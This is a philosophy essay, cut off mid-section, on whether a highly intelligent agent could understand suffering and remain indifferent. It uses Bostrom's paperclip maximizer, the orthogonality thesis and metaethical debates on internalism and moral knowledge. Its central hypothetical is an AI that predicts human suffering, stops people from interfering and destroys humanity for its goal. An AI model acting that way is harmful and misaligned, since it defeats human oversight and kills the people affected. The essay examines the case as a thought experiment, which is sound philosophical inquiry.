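# Is Indifference to Suffering a Failure of Understanding? Moral Knowledge, Intelligence and the "No True Scotsman" Objection

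## The question and the terms it depends on

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether someone can fully understand that a thing is bad and still not care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a reading of Plato by the twentieth-century philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which anyone who truly knew the Good would pursue it, whatever else they wanted. Followers of David Hume hold that knowledge motivates people only when combined with a desire. The usual test cases have been human villains, cynics and psychopaths. More recently, philosophers have asked the question about imagined machines, because they can stipulate that a machine knows everything about people and wants only one odd thing.

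The best-known of these machines is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its only final goal, meaning the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to maximize the number of paperclips. Suppose it plans to turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. It first works out exactly how people will suffer: who will starve first, how long it will take, and what parents will tell their children. Every forecast is correct. The maximizer uses the forecasts to stop anyone from interfering, then carries out the plan. Has it failed to understand something?

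In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this thesis presupposes an instrumental notion of intelligence, meaning skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. An agent that outwits the whole human race is highly intelligent in this sense, even if it is indifferent to suffering. If it lacks something, that is most likely understanding, a word people use for several different things.

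### What "understanding suffering" can mean

Knowledge comes in at least three kinds. A urologist knows *that* a large kidney stone will probably not pass by itself. She also knows *how* to break the stone up, a skill she could not have learned from reading alone. But if she has never had a stone, her patient knows something she does not, which is *what it is like* to have one. The paperclip maximizer knows every fact about human pain that is useful for prediction, and it knows how to cause pain and how to stop it. The thought experiment leaves open whether it also knows what pain is like.

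None of this includes the thought that pain is bad. Separating four things people mean by "understanding suffering" helps to include that thought and keep it distinct from the rest.

*Predictive understanding* is having a model of something good enough to predict and influence it. The maximizer has this by stipulation, and a competent torturer has it on a smaller scale. *Experiential understanding* is knowing what a state such as pain is like by having had it or something like it. *Evaluative understanding* is grasping that something is good or bad, or gives reasons for action, and why. For example, someone might grasp that a patient's agony is bad for him and that this gives anyone nearby a reason to fetch help. *Being moved* is having some motivation to act on a judgement or an experience, even if other motives outweigh it. A tired nurse who hears the patient and feels some motivation to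 get up, but stays in her chair, is still moved in this sense.

Unlike the other three, being moved is not obviously a form of understanding. It is included because of how people talk. "If you really understood what you were doing to her, you would stop" may be a prediction about how knowledge affects people, which a single well-informed person who carries on would refute. It may also be an unstated definition of understanding, under which nobody who carries on counts as having understood. A speaker who retreats from the prediction to the definition invites the charge of a *no true Scotsman* move. That move saves a general claim from a counterexample by redefining a term so that the counterexample no longer counts. This shift is easy to make, which is one reason disputes such as the one between David Pearce and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, over a superintelligence that does not care about suffering,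 are hard to settle.

### Views about moral judgement

Evaluative understanding raises questions in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, burning a cat for fun would be wrong even if the whole town approved.

*Cognitivism* is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. If Anna thinks that she ought to keep a promise, a cognitivist takes her to believe something about the promise, much as she believes that she made it on a Tuesday, and she may be mistaken about either. Non-cognitivists take her judgement to be closer to a desire than to a belief. A realist has to be some sort of cognitivist, but Mackie was a cognitivist who rejected realism. He thought that moral judgements are systematically false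 because they attribute to actions a kind of property that nothing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral talk, as Mackie saw it, to talk about unicorns.

Most philosophers accept that people are ordinarily motivated to act on their moral judgements. If Anna judges that she should keep her promise rather than stop to help a stranger, she will ordinarily feel some motivation to keep it, and if she changes her mind, her motivation will ordinarily shift to helping the stranger. Philosophers disagree about whether this link is necessary. *Motivational internalism* is the view that making a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, so if Anna says "I ought to keep my promise" and feels no motivation at all to keep it, she has not really made the judgement. *Motivational externalism* is the view that a moral judgement motivates a person only if she also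 has a separate desire, such as a desire to do the right thing or to have her neighbours think well of her. On this view, Anna could lack any such desire and still judge that she ought to keep her promise, but the judgement would not motivate her.

The obvious test case is the *amoralist*, someone who appears to judge that acts are right or wrong but is not motivated at all by those judgements. Externalists can accept that such a person really makes moral judgements, while strict internalists cannot. Many internalists hold a milder view, however. Dung distinguishes the strict view from a conditional one, on which a moral judgement motivates a person provided that they are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed woman who judges that she ought to answer a friend's letter but feels no motivation to do so is a problem only for the strict view.

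The last term is the *Humean theory of motivation*, the view that beliefs lead people to act only when combined with a desire. A sick man may be certain that an antibiotic will cure him, but on this theory he will not swallow it unless he also wants something, such as to get well.

### Why three of these views collide

Each of these views has its attractions, and the trouble starts when someone tries to hold several at once. Michael Smith made the difficulty famous in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates its three propositions, which come to this:

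1. The judgement that it is right to do something expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact (cognitivism).
2. Someone who judges that it is right to do something has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it (internalism).
3. Motivation takes a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are "distinct existences" (the Humean theory).

The three views contradict each other if we set aside the qualification "other things being equal". If cognitivism is true, Anna's judgement that she ought to keep her promise is a belief. Internalism implies that anyone with that belief must have some motivation to keep the promise. The Humean theory implies that motivation requires a desire, so anyone with the belief must also have the desire. But if beliefs and desires are distinct existences, either can occur without the other, so someone could share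 Anna's belief and have no desire to keep the promise. Such a person would be both possible and impossible, so at least one of the three views must be false.

Smith sorts well-known philosophers by what they give up, and each choice leads to a different account of the paperclip maximizer. A. J. Ayer gave up cognitivism. On a view like his, the maximizer lacks an attitude that most people have, but it hasn't overlooked a moral fact, because there is none. Philippa Foot, at least in her work of the early 1970s, gave up internalism, so a maximizer could correctly believe that its plan is wrong and have no desire that the belief could engage. John McDowell gave up the Humean theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who do this trace a failure of motivation to a failure of cognition. On their view, the maximizer's indifference would be evidence that it has not fully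 understood what it is doing.

The words "other things being equal" allow Smith to keep all three propositions. On Smith's analysis, to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that everyone would want it done if they were fully rational. Rationality then requires anyone with this belief to have the matching desire. People can be irrational, though, so they can have the belief without the desire, and the two remain distinct. The analysis depends on a large assumption, that fully rational agents would all end up wanting the same things. Smith accepts that if they would not, talk of moral obligation rests on a false presupposition. A perfectly rational paperclip maximizer, if there could be one, would cast doubt on the assumption that rational agents would agree. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concludes that the book's own attempt to vindicate morality along these lines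 fails, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Thirty years on, Smith still considers the three-way clash the central organizing problem of metaethics. Not everyone would rank it that highly, but Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, also uses it to lay out the main positions on moral motivation.

### From intelligence to morality in three steps

Some people think that the paperclip maximizer is impossible, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be moral. Dung examines a version of the argument that comes from Olle Häggström. It has three steps:

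1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
3. Learning them would move it to act on them.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts. The claim that an intelligent agent would learn them also assumes that they are knowable, since there might be moral truths that nobody could ever find out. The claim that learning them would move the agent requires a strong form of internalism. If moral judgement moves only psychologically normal agents, it need not move a paperclip maximizer.

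Even if strong internalism is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from the three steps, because internalists claim only that there will be *some* moral motivation. An agent with a faint reluctance to kill and a far stronger desire for paperclips would satisfy all three steps and still kill everyone. The conclusion would follow if moral motivation overrode all other motivation, as in Mackie's version of Plato, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers reject the idea that it ordinarily does.

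The argument also works only if "learn" has one meaning throughout. If learning a moral fact means becoming able to state it, defend it and apply it to new cases, then great intelligence is quite plausibly enough, but it is an open question whether motivation would follow. If nobody has learned a moral fact until it motivates them, then the link to motivation is guaranteed, but the claim that intelligence would produce this kind of learning needs an argument.

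Professional philosophers disagree about the premises. In 2020, 1,785 of them completed a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Dung gives the figures for specialists in metaethics, and PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the totals for everyone who answered each question.

| Accept or lean towards | Metaethicists (%) | All respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.4 | 62.1 |
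| Moral anti-realism | 25.9 | 26.1 |
| Motivational internalism | 41.2 | 41.0 |
| Motivational externalism | 44.8 | 39.3 |

The rows do not sum to 100, partly because some respondents chose neither answer and partly because respondents could endorse more than one. On internalism, about 12% of the full sample were undecided and another 6% found the question too unclear to answer, according to PhilPapers.

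The argument needs both realism, which has a clear majority, and internalism, which does not. If the two views were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would lower that figure. The PhilPapers question also did not specify a strength of internalism, so the 41% includes an unknown number of people whose internalism is too weak for the argument. These figures don't show which view is true, but the argument relies on a combination that most specialists do not hold.

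As for the paperclip maximizer and what, if anything, is wrong with it, there are four main answers:

1. It lacks a piece of knowledge, most likely knowledge of what suffering is like, and would care if it had it.
2. It lacks a kind of knowledge that includes caring, however fluently it can recite moral truths.
3. It knows the moral facts and disregards them.
4. It has made no mistake, and only has different values.

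## The view that indifference to suffering is ignorance

The first of the four answers is that the paperclip maximizer, like the urologist who has never had a kidney stone, lacks some knowledge about suffering. On this view, it would care if it gained that knowledge, much as a doctor who passes a stone may then prescribe painkillers more freely.

The boldest recent defender of this view is David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) called the human inability to take another being's point of view "an intellectual failure to grasp an objective feature of the natural world". A year later he defended the idea against Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his comments.

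### Pearce's argument

Pearce's remarks add up to an argument with four premises:

1. The badness of agony is part of what agony is like. A state that did not feel awful to the one in it would not be agony.
2. What agony is like is a feature of the world. An agent that does not know it is ignorant of something, however well it predicts behavior.
3. Nobody can know what agony is like and be indifferent to it, because being disturbing is part of the experience.
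4. No point of view is privileged. A person's own agony seems to matter more than a stranger's only because she has better access to it.

Pearce concludes that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

The psychopath is an obvious counterexample, since he often knows that his victims suffer. Pearce grants this, and also that a psychopath may predict people better than they predict themselves. But he thinks that representing another mind is a matter of degree, and that the psychopath does it badly. If someone enjoys watching others squirm, his pleasure distorts his picture of their panic. Pearce compares him to a person with an electrode that makes everything seem funny by stimulating part of his brain. That person would laugh even while watching his own child drown, but he would not have discovered that drowning is funny.

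People with mirror-touch synesthesia, a rare condition, are at the other extreme. When they see someone else being hurt, they can feel a similar pain themselves. Pearce argues that someone with a perfected form of the condition could not wantonly harm anyone, because it would be like harming themselves. He calls a mind that had this kind of access to every sentient being, along with ordinary analytical ability, a "full-spectrum superintelligence".

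Pearce accepts that a machine with no experiences could turn everyone into paperclips, and he considers this a real danger. But he doubts that such a machine would deserve to be called superintelligent, and he denies that a mind that knew what agony was like could go on doing so.

### What Mary learns

The usual support for the second premise is a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying color vision through a black-and-white monitor. She knows all the physical facts about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

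Pearce needs only the claim that Mary lacked some knowledge, not the conclusion about physicalism. The paperclip maximizer could be in her position, with a complete account of nerves, hormones and screams but no idea what suffering feels like.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact. Once she has seen a tomato, she can recognize red by sight, remember it and imagine it. On this view, gaining these abilities gives her no new information, just as learning to whistle wouldn't. If that is right, the maximizer may know every truth about pain and still lack a skill, one it has no obvious use for if it can already predict what people in pain will do.

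A third possibility suits Pearce better. Some philosophers think that Mary becomes acquainted with red, roughly as a traveler who has read everything about Lisbon becomes acquainted with the city by going there. Acquaintance is a kind of knowledge, but not knowledge of a fact. *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* uses this reply, along with the one about abilities, to block Jackson's argument against physicalism. The acquaintance reply leaves Pearce's second premise more or less intact, though he would have to stop saying that the maximizer is missing a fact.

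Even so, Mary is an imperfect model, because seeing red gives her no new aims, whereas Pearce thinks that discovering agony would change what an agent wants. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, adapts her story to pain. Kahane argues that an agent who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or what there is reason to do. This is an argument against theories on which people's reasons depend on their own motivations. If a woman who has never felt pain, and has no wishes about it either way, burns her hand, it is natural to say that she has found out that pain is bad, and odd to say only that she has come to dislike it.

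It may be odd, but a follower of Hume can say it. On a Humean account, the burn gives her a strong new desire for the feeling to stop, and she learns that burns produce feelings she wants to stop. This is also new knowledge, though not of a reason that was there all along.

### Whether anyone can feel that pain is bad

Pearce's first premise is that the badness of agony is in the experience, which is a stronger claim than that people in agony want it to stop. Many philosophers think that a sensation of pain need not be disliked, and that a pain nobody minds is not bad in itself. They have often inferred that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that this inference fails, and that the badness could still be due to how pain feels. For instance, minding a pain might change what the whole experience is like, and the changed experience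 might be what is bad. Pearce can accept this because his claim is about agony, not every sensation that doctors would classify as pain. Whether people can feel pain without minding it is partly a clinical question.

In *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, Rawlette (2008) develops the premise into a full theory of value. She argues that all good experiences, from a hot bath to a good joke, share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as "goodness", and that bad experiences share a felt quality of badness. She identifies intrinsic goodness and badness with these qualities. A woman with a migraine can therefore feel that her state is bad without having to infer it from a moral theory.

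The classic objection to theories like this is G. E. Moore's open question argument. It seems sensible to ask whether something pleasant is good, but if goodness simply were pleasantness, this would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Rawlette (2016), in *The feeling of value*, defends her account against Moore, and Pearce says that for one's own unbearable agony the question isn't open at all. He is surely right that nobody in such agony wonders whether it is bad for her. But he calls her agony "subjectively disvaluable", and a bystander who agrees can still ask whether it gives *him* a reason to do anything.

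Neil Sinhababu has defended a related view. He argues that people disagree about morality so widely that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable, but that introspection is more reliable. A person can tell by attending to her experience of lemon yellow that it is bright, and Sinhababu thinks she can tell in the same way that her pleasure is good.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) that even if people have this special access to their own experiences, it doesn't help. Suppose first that goodness is something beyond the natural world. Pleasure is part of the natural world, which for Carlsmith includes whatever we can describe without evaluating it, so close contact with pleasure gives us only more description. Someone could reply that we also have a faculty for perceiving goodness, but then people who value autonomy or friendship could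 claim such a faculty too, and pleasure would lose its special status.

If goodness is instead identical with some natural property, we learn what pleasure is like by experiencing it, but not whether "good" refers to pleasure or to something else, such as the satisfaction of desires. Carlsmith says that to settle this, we would have to work out how the concept picks out its object and then find out what that object is.

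Rawlette has a reply to this second argument, because she claims to explain where the concept of intrinsic value comes from. If we got the idea of badness from experiences like migraines, that explains why the word refers to them. But suppose she is right, and the paperclip maximizer learns that human agony has the quality people call badness. It can then use the word correctly and agree that its plan will produce more badness than anything in history. The discovery will change its plan only if knowing about the quality motivates it. That is Pearce's third premise, and neither the story of Mary nor Rawlette's analysis establishes it.

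### Jane, the cow and the view from nowhere

The fourth premise is meant to extend the argument from one's own agony to everyone else's. Pearce illustrated it with Jane, a woman in a LessWrong guide to decision theory. The guide described decision theory as the study of what a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power would choose. In its example, Jane chooses to have a hamburger because she wants one.

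Pearce objected that the cow's preference not to have its throat slit is much stronger than Jane's preference for a hamburger. Jane would lose little by sparing the cow, because she would enjoy a veggie burger almost as much. She goes ahead because she feels her own craving vividly and grasps the cow's terror only dimly. That difference reflects the limits of her perception. If she takes it to show that her craving matters more, she is making the same kind of mistake as someone who thinks that distant mountains are small.

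Pearce argues that Jane ought to adopt the "view from nowhere", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for a conception of the world that does not depend on the position of the person who holds it. Astronomers came closer to such a conception when they stopped putting the Earth at the center, and Pearce wants decision theorists to stop putting any one person there. This only requires Jane to stop favoring a weaker preference over a stronger one because the weaker one is hers. She doesn't have to treat all creatures equally, since Pearce thinks a cow's preferences always outweigh a mosquito's. Nor does she have to weigh the suffering of beings too far away for her to affect, or believe in moral facts.

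But suppose that Jane accepts all of Pearce's descriptions and gives up every false belief he attributes to her. She agrees that the cow's terror is as real as her craving, and far stronger, and that there is nothing special about her place in the universe. She can still order the burger. To reach his conclusion, Pearce needs a further principle, that a rational agent acts on the strongest preference affected by her choice, whoever has it. He may be right about that, but it is a principle about what to do, and Jane could reject it without having any false beliefs about what the cow feels.

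One of Pearce's own examples shows the difficulty. Jane and a second woman, Jill, own slaves in a slaveholding society. Pearce describes both as knowing that the slaves want freedom more than their owners want a comfortable life, but only Jill frees hers. He could answer that Jane knows this only intellectually, and that she would free her slaves if she felt their longing as they do. That may be true, but then the feeling would change her mind, and the impartial picture of the world would not explain the change.

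Pearce has a better argument that compares other people with one's own future self. If Jill spends her savings today, she overrides her future pensioner self's strong preference not to be destitute. She cannot find that preference by introspection now, yet most people think it would be irrational for her to ignore it. Pearce asks why it should then be rational for her to ignore the slaves' preferences, which she can't find by introspection either. The natural answer is that Jill will become the pensioner but will never become one of the slaves. Pearce rejects this because he regards our ordinary notions of personal identity as false, though useful for survival. The step from one's own pain to everyone's therefore depends on a disputed theory of what persons are. Humeans can also reject the comparison by saying that neglecting the pensioner is irrational only if Jill already cares about her.

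Nagel defended a similar step without relying on the theory of persons. He argued that a sufferer can see that her pain is bad without any idea of herself, because even a creature with no conception of being one individual among others could see that its pain is bad. This is a good observation about pain, since a screaming infant plainly isn't thinking "this is bad *for me*". But the infant also isn't thinking that everyone has a reason to stop infants' pain, and a thought can leave out whose pain it is without applying to everyone's pain.

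### Compassion as a way of knowing

If an impartial picture doesn't move Jane, closer contact with the cow might. In *Compassionate Moral Realism*, Colin Marshall argues that compassionate people have a valuable kind of contact with reality that nobody else can get, which he calls being "in touch". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person is in touch with a property of an object when the object has that property and her experience *of that object* reveals it to her. Imagine that Mary can see color only as far as the tip of her nose, which is exactly the same red as the rose in front of her. She sees the rose and that shade of red, but she isn't in touch with the redness of the rose, because she sees the red only on her nose.

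Suppose two men out walking come across a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. Rahman is pained by the sight and wants to help, while Rupert steps back and watches with cool curiosity. They may have all the same beliefs about the wombat, but Marshall thinks only Rahman is in touch with its pain, because his distress resembles the pain closely enough to reveal it and includes an urge to make it stop. Marshall then counts something as objectively bad if everyone in touch with it would feel averse to it. He claims less for this than Pearce would. He wants to show that moral people are not dupes, but he doesn't try to show that reason compels everyone to be moral.

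Marshall himself supplies the hardest case for the theory. A third walker, Ruphurt, sees the wombat and feels excruciating pain in his own leg. His pain is more like the wombat's than Rahman's is, but he wants only for his own leg to stop hurting. Pearce's mirror-touch synesthetes raise the same problem, since they could end their pain by looking away. Marshall answers that Ruphurt, like Mary with her red nose, feels the right quality in the wrong place.

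The review doubts that this answer is available. On the theory of pain that Marshall uses, Rahman's distress has the content of a command, roughly "change that state in that foot!" Commands are neither true nor false, so his distress can represent the wombat accurately only with the help of some belief about it. But Ruphurt can also believe that this is how it feels to be the wombat. If a belief is enough to put Rahman in touch with how the wombat feels, it should be enough for Ruphurt, who then has the knowledge without the compassion. The review adds that in several studies the emotions that led people to help others were slightly pleasant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compassion has to resemble pain. It also describes an imaginary drug, the Intention-Stopper, that lets people feel compassion but prevents them from acting on it. Anyone who took it would have all of Marshall's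 epistemic good without the burdens of being moral.

Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, tries to connect knowledge and motivation more tightly. Atiq defines suffering as a conscious pain together with a felt aversion to it. If Anna could be aware of Ben's suffering as directly as she is aware of her own headaches, she would feel Ben's aversion to his pain. Atiq argues, partly following Hume, that nothing in the way an aversion feels marks it as one person's rather than another's. Anna would therefore feel the aversion as her own, and so she would be averse to Ben's pain. If so, nobody could know another person's suffering in this way without feeling some desire for it to stop, although other desires might be stronger.

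This is the most careful version of the argument from ignorance, but Atiq concedes that probably nobody has ever had such knowledge. Devoted nurses lack it too, so lacking it can't explain why torturers don't care and nurses do. Atiq replies that empathy approximates the missing knowledge, and that people respond to empathy in better and worse ways. Suppose Anna is distressed by Ben's pain, and can either help him or take a pill to dull her distress. On this view, taking the pill resembles wishful thinking, because she would be turning away from something real because it is hard to bear, while staying to help would show intellectual courage.

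Atiq agrees with a possible objection that people turn their attention away from things all the time without doing anything wrong. In Atiq's view, it is a vice to avoid something because it is painful to know, but not merely to have no interest in it. That seems a fair description of people who cross the street to avoid a beggar. But by this standard the paperclip maximizer's indifference is not a vice, because it isn't avoiding anything. Human agony does not upset it, and it has no interest in the subject beyond what it needs for its forecasts.

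### The appeal of paperclips

Atiq's argument works because what Anna comes to know includes a motive, and she cannot be directly aware of a motive without having it herself. The same would be true of any felt motive, so if Anna were directly aware of a fanatic's craving for paperclips, she would crave paperclips too.

A reply to Pearce on LessWrong raised this difficulty by parodying his argument. According to the parody, people who don't want to fill the universe with paperclips have simply failed to understand how appealing paperclips are. If indifference to agony is proof of ignorance, then indifference to paperclips should be too, and humans are in no position to criticize a paperclip maximizer for its ignorance.

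Earlier in the same discussion, Pearce argued that the two cases differ because paperclips get their value from pleasure. He imagines using imprinting, indoctrination and electrodes in the brain's reward centers to turn a man into a paperclip fanatic. Paperclips would seem supremely valuable to this man, but only because of signals from the parts of his brain that produce pleasure and pain. If those connections were cut, or if he were given drugs that block dopamine and opioids, he would see paperclips as bits of bent wire. If he were intelligent, he would learn enough neuroscience to work this out, and Pearce thinks he would then see that the value had never been in the paperclips. Agony is different because its awfulness doesn't come from any object outside it.

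Pearce has found a real difference between feelings and the things that people have feelings about. A paperclip can exist without the value someone feels it has, but agony can't exist without its awfulness. It's less clear that learning this would cure the fanatic. A mother who learns which hormones made her love her baby does not usually stop loving it. The discovery would undermine the fanatic's desire only if the desire rested on a belief that paperclips are valuable apart from anyone's feelings about them, and the desire need not rest on that belief.

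Pearce's own remarks about the brain also count against his argument. In the same discussion he pointed out that heroin is said to produce bliss without desire, and that boosting dopamine while blocking the opioid system can produce desire without pleasure. If people can want things that give them no pleasure, then the desire for paperclips doesn't have to depend on pleasure. And if bliss can occur without desire, then an agent could know what bliss is like and have no desire to produce more of it, which counts against the version of his third premise that concerns pleasure.

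He also considered the stranger possibility that a mind might have a second scale of value, on which "clippiness" felt good independently of pleasure. He wondered how such a mind would choose between clippiness and bliss, and admitted that he was floundering. His best guess was that the world contains only one such scale, from agony to bliss.

The guess may be correct, but the maximizer needs no such scale at all, because it can pursue paperclips without enjoying them. Pearce can still say that the maximizer has no idea what agony is like. Finding out would stop it only if what it felt could affect its choices, and an agent that chooses purely by the expected number of paperclips would continue as before.

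## The view that moral knowledge includes being moved

Pearce thinks the maximizer would start to care if it learned what agony is like. A much older tradition holds that caring is part of moral knowledge, so nobody can learn that a plan is wrong without being moved against it. On this view, if the maximizer can recite every argument against its plan and still feels no reluctance, it hasn't learned that the plan is wrong, only something similar, such as which sentences people accept.

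### Socrates and Aristotle on acting against knowledge

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates holds that someone who knows what is good and bad will never act against that knowledge. He says most people disagree, believing that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure, anger or fear overcomes them. He complains that they think of knowledge as a slave that any other force can drag about.

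Socrates argues from premises that he thinks ordinary people would grant. They would say that heavy drinking is bad because it leads to disease and poverty, which are painful, and that surgery is good, although it hurts, because it brings health and prevents worse pain later. They can name no good except pleasure and no evil except pain, so Socrates treats "good" and "pleasant" as two names for one thing. Saying that a drinker does evil because pleasure overcomes him then means that he does evil because *good* overcomes him, which sounds absurd. Socrates can make sense of this only if the drinker is accepting a large evil in exchange for a small good. Nobody would do that if he judged their sizes correctly, but a nearby pleasure looks bigger than a distant pain. Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree", and that the cure is skill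 in measuring pleasures and pains.

Socrates' argument resembles Pearce's comparison of Jane to someone who thinks distant mountains are small. But Socrates is weighing one man's pleasures against the same man's later pains, such as the drinker's disease. To show that cruelty is ignorance too, he would have to show that the cruel man has mismeasured something he wants. The maximizer has correctly measured everything it wants. Even in the drinker's case, Socrates has to assume that people who judge the sizes of pleasures and pains correctly will choose the larger good, and a doctor who smokes seems to be a counterexample.

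In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objected that Socrates' theory conflicts with experience, since a man who gives in to temptation does not think the act good before the temptation arrives. But Aristotle kept much of the theory by distinguishing several ways of knowing. People can know something without having it in mind. They can know a general rule, such as that dry food is good for them, and not realize that the food in front of them is dry. Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk has his knowledge in one sense and lacks it in another. Aristotle thought that strong passions put people in a similar condition, because anger and lust visibly alter the body.

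What people say in this condition does little to prove that they know it. A drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles, and a beginner can string together the sentences of a science before understanding them. To know something, a person has to make it part of himself, "and that takes time". A man who says "I really shouldn't" as he reaches for the cake speaks like an actor on stage. Aristotle concluded that Socrates was more or less right, because passion overpowers only the man's perception of the particular case, not his general knowledge.

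Later philosophers who say that an unmoved person is only mouthing moral words make much the same comparison. But we could find out that the drunk doesn't understand Empedocles without watching how he behaves, by asking him what a line means or what follows from it. The maximizer would answer such questions about its plan perfectly, and no passion clouds its mind. It is less like the man with the cake than like Aristotle's profligate, who pursues pleasure by choice and without inner conflict.

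Aristotle also made a stronger claim, that practical wisdom leads to action and requires all the moral virtues, so no one who has it could willingly do the worst things. On this view, the maximizer lacks practical wisdom. But practical wisdom is by definition the wisdom of people who live well, and a cruel person who lacked it might still know that cruelty is wrong.

### McDowell and Murdoch on seeing what matters

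In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell used the example of kindness to try to make the Socratic claim plausible again. Suppose Ruth is leaving for a party when a friend rings in obvious distress, and she stays to talk. If she needed a further incentive, such as a reputation for being nice, staying would not be an act of kindness. McDowell infers that her sensitivity to what the situation requires fully explains why she stays. A virtue is whatever explains the acts that manifest it, so kindness is this sensitivity. A reliable sensitivity to how things are is a form of knowledge, so kindness is too.

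Paul gets the same phone call and goes to the party, which is a difficulty for this view. If he sees exactly what Ruth sees, then seeing it can't fully explain why she stays, and something else, such as concern for her friends, must also move her. McDowell accepts that inference, so he denies that Paul sees exactly what Ruth sees. Paul may know that his friend is miserable and that he could help, and he may even say that he ought to stay, but his desire to go out has clouded his appreciation of what he knows.

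McDowell's argument for this draws on Aristotle's ranking of the self-controlled person, who does the right thing while longing to do something else, below the virtuous person, who has no such struggle. McDowell explains the difference by saying that for a virtuous person the demands of the situation *silence* competing reasons, while for others they only outweigh them. A brave woman cares about her own survival, but when courage requires her to stay, she does not see the danger as a reason to leave. Anyone still tempted by the party therefore sees the situation differently from Ruth.

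This describes some cases well. Few parents weigh visiting their child in the hospital against using their concert tickets. But a firefighter can regard the risk to her life as a good reason to stay outside, go in without hesitating, and seem no less brave. If a virtuous person can have outweighed reasons to act otherwise, two people could agree about all the reasons and still act differently.

A follower of Hume will want to split Ruth's perception into a fact that anyone can know (that her friend is in trouble) and a desire that Ruth brings to it. McDowell argues that this desire can't just be concern for her friends, because that would equally explain her helping a friend when she thought she shouldn't. It would have to be something like a desire to live as one should, and McDowell thinks nobody can write down what that involves, because however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically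 will strike us as wrong in some cases. To know what the desire is for, one has to appreciate particular situations as the virtuous person does, so the Humean can't describe the desire separately and then add it to the facts.

Even if McDowell is right that nobody can write the rules down, a maximizer that predicts people doesn't need written rules. It could learn from examples which features of a situation a kind person would notice, and extend the pattern to new cases as reliably as Ruth does. McDowell says that we understand a virtuous person's actions when we can "share, or at least comprehend" her sense of what is salient. If it is possible to comprehend this sense without sharing it, then it is possible to grasp moral matters without being moved, and McDowell needs a reason to deny that this grasp is moral knowledge.

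McDowell denies that anyone can demonstrate the rationality of virtue from a standpoint outside it, and he says his remarks on weakness of will are meant only to show that nobody should dismiss the Socratic view out of hand. More recently, *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) supports his claim, against Philippa Foot, that people have moral reasons whatever they desire.

Iris Murdoch's essay *The Idea of Perfection*, in The Yale Review, contains the best-known answer to how Paul might start to see what Ruth sees. A mother, M, thinks that her son has married a vulgar and childish girl, D, though M always behaves beautifully toward D. Murdoch supposes that D has since emigrated or died, so any change must happen in M's mind. M tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar,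 and youthful rather than childish.

Murdoch calls what M is doing *attention*, a word she borrows from the French philosopher Simone Weil for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". M's outward behavior never changes, but Murdoch thinks M has achieved something morally, and that most of moral life consists of efforts like M's. In Murdoch's view, what people have learned to see has usually settled a decision by the time they face it, and someone who attended perfectly would have no choices left to make.

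Murdoch admits that other people might say M was deluding herself, and that "reality" is a normative word in her account. She uses "looking" as the neutral word and keeps "attention" for the good kind of looking. In these terms, the maximizer has looked at human beings more closely than anyone else has, but without attention. M, by contrast, began as a well-intentioned woman who wanted to be fair. If attention has to be just and loving from the start, then the maximizer lacks moral knowledge *because* it doesn't care, and more information or intelligence wouldn't help. Murdoch's account therefore counts against the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn the moral facts and so become good.

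### Moral words without moral judgements

McDowell and Murdoch describe unusually good people. Motivational internalists make a claim about everyone who makes moral judgements, so they have to explain why some people call things wrong but don't seem to mind doing them.

R. M. Hare observed in 1952 that a writer can put a word in inverted commas to show that it expresses other people's standards and not her own. *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson 2017) gives the example of someone who says that "justice" around here involves a remarkable number of public beatings. She isn't calling the beatings just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which an unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong".

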